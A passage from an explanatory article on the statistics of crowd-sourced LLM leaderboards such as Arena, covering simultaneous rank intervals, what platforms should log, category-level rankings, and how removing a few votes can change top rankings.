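The percentage of extra votes needed falls as the leaderboard grows, because the correction for many pairs has already made the thresholds strict. For 45 models, it is 29% if the best stake is known. If it isn't, averaging over five gamblers, one of whom has the best stake, raises the figure to at most about 49%. Stopping early can save some or all of these extra votes when the gaps between models are large.

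In Khosravi and Huo's benchmark tests, the loss was even smaller. At a planned look halfway through the questions, their method established at least as many orderings as the best standard method on five of six benchmarks and was four percentage points behind on the sixth. At earlier looks, the standard methods established more. Their method also takes advantage of knowing how many questions remain, which is not possible with an open-ended stream of votes.

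A leaderboard could also keep its Bradley–Terry fit and publish official rank intervals on dates set in advance. With 45 models and 12 dates a year, splitting the 5% error allowance equally gives a threshold of 4.60, the same as the e-process figure for unlimited looks. The Bradley–Terry fit also uses indirect comparisons, so it would need far fewer votes per pair. The guarantee would cover only those 12 tables, and the platform would have to mark the daily table as provisional.

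Khosravi and Huo's method also requires a fixed set of models, but leaderboards keep adding new ones. A Bonferroni correction can accommodate them by giving the k-th model to arrive an error allowance of α/(k(k − 1)), shared among its comparisons with earlier models. These allowances total at most α, however many models arrive. Each comparison with the 427th model would then take about 45% more battles than if the platform had known from the start that there would be 427 models.

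### What a platform has to log and publish

Outsiders cannot recover the sampling probabilities from comparison counts if the choice of pair depends on the prompt. Suppose half of all prompts are about coding and half are about writing. The platform shows models A and B on 2% of coding prompts and 1% of writing prompts, and people prefer A 80% of the time on coding and 50% of the time on writing. A's true win rate against B is 65%. But two thirds of the votes come from coding prompts, so the recorded win rate is 70%, and applying the same weight to all of the pair's votes doesn't change that. Weighting each coding vote by 1/0.02 = 50 and each writing vote by 1/0.01 = 100 gives the true rate of 65%.

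The most important addition to a public record of votes is therefore the probability, for each battle, that the platform would choose that pair of models for that prompt, as it stood just before the choice. The platform has to log this probability at the time, because its sampling rule may depend on scores and traffic that change by the hour. Arena describes its adjustments to the sampling rule mainly in words, which are not enough to calculate these probabilities.

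Outside analysts also need:

- every vote in order, including ties and any votes that the platform later removed, with the reason for removal
- an anonymous label for each chat and user, so that they can group related votes
- the dates on which each model joined, left or changed behind the same name
- for PP-Rank, the AI judge's predictions on prompts with and without votes, or the answers needed to produce them.

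Pairwise e-processes need less information than PP-Rank. The complete sequence of votes is enough if the choice of pair depends only on earlier votes and not on the prompt. But using a selected sample of votes can invalidate the test, because whoever selected it may have known the results.

A platform that cannot release individual votes could publish the covariance matrix of its weighted scores, which for 427 models has about 91,000 distinct entries. With the matrix and the scores, outsiders could build simultaneous rank intervals for a planned look at the leaderboard, though they would have to trust the platform's weights.

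## How many orderings real arena votes support

Most of the intervals so far come from invented or simulated tables. Neuhof and Benjamini also applied their method to real votes from Arena's public dataset of about 140,000 battles. They kept the 45 models with more than 2,000 battles, counted "both are bad" votes as ties, and fitted the scores with a version of Arena's own software. They then used the scores and their covariances to build a 95% rank interval for each model, with Holm's correction.

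### Three kinds of interval for the same 45 models

They print these intervals next to Arena's rank spreads. The two agree exactly for 23 of the 45 models. Holm's interval is wider for 21 models and narrower for one, and no endpoint differs by more than three places. Under both methods, Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only model with a single possible rank. The average rank spread covers 7.4 places and the average Holm interval covers 8.2.

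The two methods give such similar results because their thresholds are close. For models with equal margins of error, Arena's rule uses a threshold of 2.77 standard errors of the difference. Holm's threshold starts at 3.25 and falls to about 3.05 once half of a model's comparisons are settled.

These Holm intervals have only marginal coverage, so we can't infer from their closeness to Arena's spreads how wide simultaneous intervals would be. Nobody appears to have published simultaneous intervals for a whole Arena table. Neuhof and Benjamini give an example in their companion paper, but it uses the MMLU benchmark.

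The 45 printed scores and margins still allow a rough calculation. The last column below gives the results, assuming independent errors and using the Bonferroni threshold for 990 pairs, 4.05 standard errors. This assumption seems reasonable here, since combining it with Holm's method reproduces the printed intervals for Command A, Llama 3.3, Mistral Small 3.2 and Magistral Medium.

| Place | Model | Arena's rank spread | Holm, marginal | Simultaneous, approximate |
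|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | o3 | 2–7 | 2–7 | 2–7 |
| 8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4–8 | 4–8 | 3–8 |
| 11 | Kimi K2 | 9–19 | 9–20 | 9–24 |
| 20 | Gemma 3 27B | 14–24 | 11–24 | 11–25 |
| 24 | Grok 3 Mini (High) | 19–29 | 17–29 | 11–30 |
| 28 | Mistral Small 3.2 | 24–32 | 21–32 | 19–35 |
| 32 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 27–32 | 25–35 | 25–35 |
| 45 | Magistral Medium | 43–45 | 44–45 | 41–45 |

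The simultaneous intervals span about 11 places on average. The difference is small at the top of the leaderboard and large in the middle, especially for models with wide score intervals. Grok 3 Mini (High), for example, goes from 11 possible places to 20.

The best ranks also imply that Arena's rule separates 847 of the 990 pairs (86%), while the stricter simultaneous threshold separates about 763 (77%). Most of the order therefore holds under the stricter threshold, but about 84 pairs that Arena's rule separates are no longer separated.

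Arena's rule divides the table into five blocks, with breaks after places 1, 8, 32 and 40, and puts every model in a block above every model in the blocks below. The pairs lost under the simultaneous threshold remove the breaks after places 32 and 40. A reader could still say with 95% confidence that the first eight models in the table are the true top eight of the 45, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best of them, but the order of the other seven would be mostly uncertain.

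Magistral Medium, in last place, is the only model whose Holm interval is narrower than its rank spread. It is 19.6 points behind Mistral Small 3.1, and Arena's rule would need a gap of 22.2 points, the sum of their margins, to rank one above the other. Holm's method uses the standard error of the difference instead. It has already put 42 models above Magistral Medium when it tests this pair, so few comparisons are left to correct for, and a gap of 2.4 standard errors is enough.

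The same table shows why a reader shouldn't combine marginal intervals. Magistral Medium's interval of 44–45 depends on Llama 3.3 being better, but Llama 3.3's interval of 41–45 allows it to be last. The two models are 3.1 standard errors apart, which is enough to separate them in Magistral Medium's series of tests but not in Llama 3.3's, where no easier comparisons came first. A simultaneous method avoids this conflict by giving one answer for each pair.

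### The top of the current leaderboard

The next table shows the top ten models on Arena's overall text leaderboard before Gemini 4 Neon joined it in November 2026. The copy of the leaderboard used here lists only the developers, so the model names come from Arena's page of 22 November, matched by developer, score and price.

| Place | Model | Score | Votes | Arena's rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
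| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526±10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1522±5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | 1511±6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507±6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 1504±4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503±3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1502±5 | 20,511 | 3–14 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501±4 | 64,260 | 3–14 |
| 9 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1497±4 | 62,675 | 4–20 |
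| 10 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 1497±5 | 26,806 | 4–21 |

Arena's rule separates 16 of the 45 pairs in this top ten. With simultaneous coverage for all 427 models, the threshold is 5.01 standard errors, and the printed margins suggest that only about eight pairs would pass. Gemini 4 Carbon, in first place, would have a rank interval of roughly 1–8, wider than Gemini 4 Argon's 1–4 because Carbon has a fifth as many votes. These figures are approximate because Arena rounds its scores and margins, and more pairs would pass if the margins include error shared by all models.

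Further down, even a model with many votes can have a wide rank spread, because so many models have similar scores. The model in 21st place had 132,181 votes and a margin of ±3, yet its rank spread was 13–31. The model in 24th place had 3,995 votes, a margin of ±10 and a spread of 9–50. The higher-ranked model had 33 times as many votes, but its spread still covered 19 places, compared with 42 for the other. None of the first 300 models had a spread of a single place.

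A model's place also depends on which other models are in the table. By 22 November, Gemini 4 Neon had entered in third place with 1512 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 had dropped from fourth to fifth although it still had 1507 points. A rank interval covers the true rank among the models in the table at the time, so it doesn't allow for such changes.

### Finer categories, fewer votes

Arena also publishes separate rankings by kind of prompt, language and type of conversation, each using only some of the votes. The software and IT services ranking of 22 November used 3,086,586 votes, about a third of the total, so its margins should be about 1.7 times as wide as those on the overall leaderboard.

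In smaller categories, almost the whole order of models can remain uncertain. Sargent and colleagues report that on the maths leaderboard in October 2026, the first model had a rank spread of 1–29, and the spreads of the top five covered 27 places on average. Arena's French-language ranking, as updated on 21 December 2025, had 52,096 votes for 178 models. Its first model had 179 votes, a score of 1503±47 and a spread of 1–38. The second was one point behind, with 425 votes and a spread of 1–27. Every model in the top ten had a spread that included first place.

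A model with few votes can still have a narrow rank spread. In Arena's ranking for multi-turn conversations, the leader, which appears to be Gemini 4 Carbon, had only 605 votes and a margin of ±25. On the overall leaderboard, it had seven times as many votes and a margin of ±10. Its multi-turn spread was still 1–3, because it was 39 points ahead of third place in that ranking, compared with 15 overall.

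#### Ten models on ten kinds of prompt

Avelar Menendez and colleagues computed the 100 marginal rank intervals mentioned earlier from the 140,000-vote dataset, comparing ten models on ten kinds of prompt. They excluded ties and gave each model a base score plus an adjustment for every tag the prompt carries, such as code, maths or creativity. Each interval is for a prompt with exactly one tag.

On average, those intervals cover 6.75 of the ten possible places. They determine the order of about 36% of the pairs, ranging from 27% for problem solving and for technical accuracy to about 52% for code. Part of this uncertainty comes from asking about prompts with a single tag. Many real prompts have several, so a prompt tagged only "maths" is somewhat artificial, and the fit has to separate the effect of that tag from the effects of those that usually accompany it.

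Some combinations of tags gave much sharper results. For complex coding prompts, with six tags, Qwen-Max ranked second with an interval of 1–3, and Grok-4 ranked last with an interval containing only tenth place. For creative prompts, Grok-4's interval contained only first place and Qwen-Max's was 4–10. These intervals are also marginal, and the two models stand out partly because their results are extreme. Still, the reversal is large enough to suggest that an average over all prompts hides real differences.

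The same paper reports simultaneous rank intervals for five older models, based on an earlier dataset of about 55,000 real Arena votes. Here each model's score varies linearly with the length of the prompt in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The last column of the table shows how many of the ten pairs of models these intervals resolve.

| Prompt length in tokens | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-0613 | Vicuna-7b | Pairs resolved |
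|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–87 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 of 10 |
| 131–239 | 1 | 2–3 | 2–5 | 6 of 10 |
| 240–350 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 1–5 | 5 of 10 |
| 470–973 | 1–3 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 2 of 10 |
| 1,127 or more | 1–5 | 1–5 | 1–5 | 0 of 10 |

For short prompts, these votes determine nearly the whole order. For prompts of 1,127 tokens or more, they don't determine the order of any two models, even ones as different as GPT-4-1106 and Vicuna-7b. This is because the slopes of the fitted lines are uncertain, not because the models become equally good. The effect of an error in a slope grows in proportion to prompt length, so an error of 0.1 points per token amounts to 5 points at 50 tokens and 100 points at 1,000. More votes on long prompts would narrow the intervals, as would a justified assumption that length matters less beyond some point.

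The simultaneous coverage also applies to the five models at one chosen length. A reader who searches all lengths for the one where a favourite model does best would need a stricter threshold.

#### Borrowing votes from other categories

A fully separate fit for each category wastes information if a model that does well in maths also tends to do well in code. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, use such patterns to make up for thin data. They arrange the scores in a table with a row for each category and a column for each model, and assume that the table has low rank. In their Arena analysis the rank is three. Each model then has three underlying traits, each category gives those traits different weights, and the score is the weighted sum. ("Rank" here is a term from linear algebra and has nothing to do with places on a leaderboard.)

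They took the 30 most frequently compared models from the 140,000-vote dataset and assigned each battle to one of ten categories, which left 81,150 battles. Each category had an average of about 541 battles per model, but only about 19 per pair of models. They chose three traits because, when they fitted each category separately, three patterns accounted for more than 94% of the variation in the scores, measured as a sum of squares.

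One test checked, for each of the ten categories, whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top ten, using a single critical value for all its comparisons. A decision counts as resolved when the rank interval is entirely inside or entirely outside the top ten.

| Share of votes used | Resolved, low-rank method | Resolved, separate fits | Average width, low-rank method | Average width, separate fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
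| 20% | 22% | 4% | 17.4 | 23.2 |
| 50% | 74% | 27% | 7.9 | 15.1 |
| 100% | 87% | 61% | 6.7 | 9.1 |

The low-rank method resolved more decisions with half the votes than separate fits did with all of them. In the analytical category, for example, separate fits never placed Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top ten, while the low-rank method did so in every trial with the full data.

These percentages apply to one strong model, which ranked in the top three in every category, so they don't measure the share of all pairs or all models that the votes can resolve. A model near tenth place would be much harder to classify.

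The target was 95% coverage for all ten categories together, but Li and colleagues report the average coverage per category, which was 95.8% with all the votes. That leaves an average of 0.42 misses per trial across the ten categories. From this average alone, the joint coverage could be anywhere from 58%, if no two misses fell in the same trial, to 95.8%, if the misses all fell in the same few trials. The "true" ranks in this test are also estimates, from separate fits to the full dataset.

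Borrowing votes from other categories helps least where a category already has enough of its own. On maths prompts with all the votes, both methods always placed Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top ten, but the separate fit gave a narrower interval than the low-rank method (6.1 against 7.4). When the goal was to list the top five models in each category, the low-rank method got 36% of the places wrong with 10% of the votes, against 43% for separate fits. With 50% of the votes, it got 22% wrong, against 20% for separate fits. Separate fits had an advantage in this comparison because the reference ranking came from the same method and included the same votes.

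More borrowing also increases the risk that a model's interval will be narrow but in the wrong place. If a model has an unusual strength in one category that the three traits can't represent, the method will pull its score there towards what its other results predict.

### When two votes decide first place

Rank intervals describe how much the ranking would vary if the platform collected a new set of votes in the same way, but not how much the present ranking depends on a few particular votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that removing 0.003% of the votes in one Chatbot Arena dataset was enough to change the top-ranked model.

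That percentage amounted to two votes, and removing them moved GPT-4-0125-preview into first place ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview. Both votes came from battles that GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to much weaker models, as Huang and colleagues show in an appendix. One user asked how to package Python classes so that others could install them, and preferred Vicuna-13b's answer. The other, a student, wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV, and preferred the answer from StripedHyena-Nous-7B.

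#### How to find the votes

Two votes are 0.003% of a set of roughly 60,000 to 70,000 votes. Such a set contains about two billion pairs of votes, far too many to remove each pair in turn and refit the scores. A faster method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models' scores. The effect of removing a few votes together is close to the sum of their individual effects, so the analyst can remove the most influential votes and refit once to check whether the order changes.

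The size of the effect follows from the Bradley–Terry equations. Suppose a model has N battles against opponents of about its own strength, and loses one that it had a probability p of winning. Removing that loss raises its score by about

695 · p / N points

A loss to an equal opponent has p = 0.5, while a loss to a much weaker one might have p = 0.95. Removing the loss to the weaker opponent therefore moves the score nearly twice as far, which is why the two votes were both upsets.

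For a model with 2,000 battles, removing two such upsets would raise the score by about 0.7 points, while the score's standard error would be about 7.8 points. If the model had roughly that many battles, the top two models must have been less than a point apart, and any sensible rank interval would have included first place for both. The headline result would then mainly confirm that a list without intervals can put one of two nearly tied models first because of two votes.

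#### A settled order can also be fragile

Removing a small share of the votes can also reverse an order that the intervals support. For example, if two models have 10,000 votes each, a gap of 20 points is just large enough for simultaneous intervals to separate them on a leaderboard of 45 models. Removing one ordinary loss of the lower model raises its score by about 0.035 points, so about 575 removals would close the gap. If there were enough upset losses to remove, about 300 would be enough.

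Those removals are 3–6% of the lower model's own battles. On a leaderboard with 9.2 million votes, they are 0.003–0.006% of the total. The first percentage is more informative because nearly all the other votes concern other models. Adding a million votes between models at the bottom of the list, for example, would lower the second percentage.

Collecting more votes doesn't remove this kind of fragility, because smaller gaps then become significant. If both models had 40,000 votes, a gap of 10 points would be significant, and removing about 3% of the lower model's battles, all ordinary losses, would close it. With 10,000 votes, closing the smallest significant gap required removing about 6% of them. The order of two models can therefore depend on a small share of the votes even when their intervals are narrow.

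Whether this matters depends on what might be wrong with the votes. The standard error already includes random disagreement between users, and randomly losing 0.003% of the votes would hardly ever change a settled order. But the intervals don't account for votes that are consistently biased towards one model, for instance because a group of people recognise its style and want it to win. Adding several hundred wins for a model would have about the same effect as removing several hundred of its losses.

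The result does not show that the two influential votes were mistakes. A model with a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent should still lose one battle in 20 on average, and the fit allows for such losses. Removing them for one model while keeping them for its rival would bias the comparison. The fit uses only which models met and which won, not the prompts. As Huang and colleagues point out, the set of votes that changes the ranking may therefore not be unique. A different loss to Vicuna-13b would have had the same effect, whatever the user had asked. Reading the two conversations can reveal whether something went wrong in them, but not why first place was so close.

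Huang and colleagues found that rankings from MT-bench, a separate set of comparisons, were notably more robust than those from Chatbot Arena. They suggest this is probably because MT-bench used expert voters and carefully written prompts. They may be right, but larger gaps between the models would produce the same result, because it takes more votes to change the order of models that are further apart. Replacing people with AI judges made no consistent difference to robustness.
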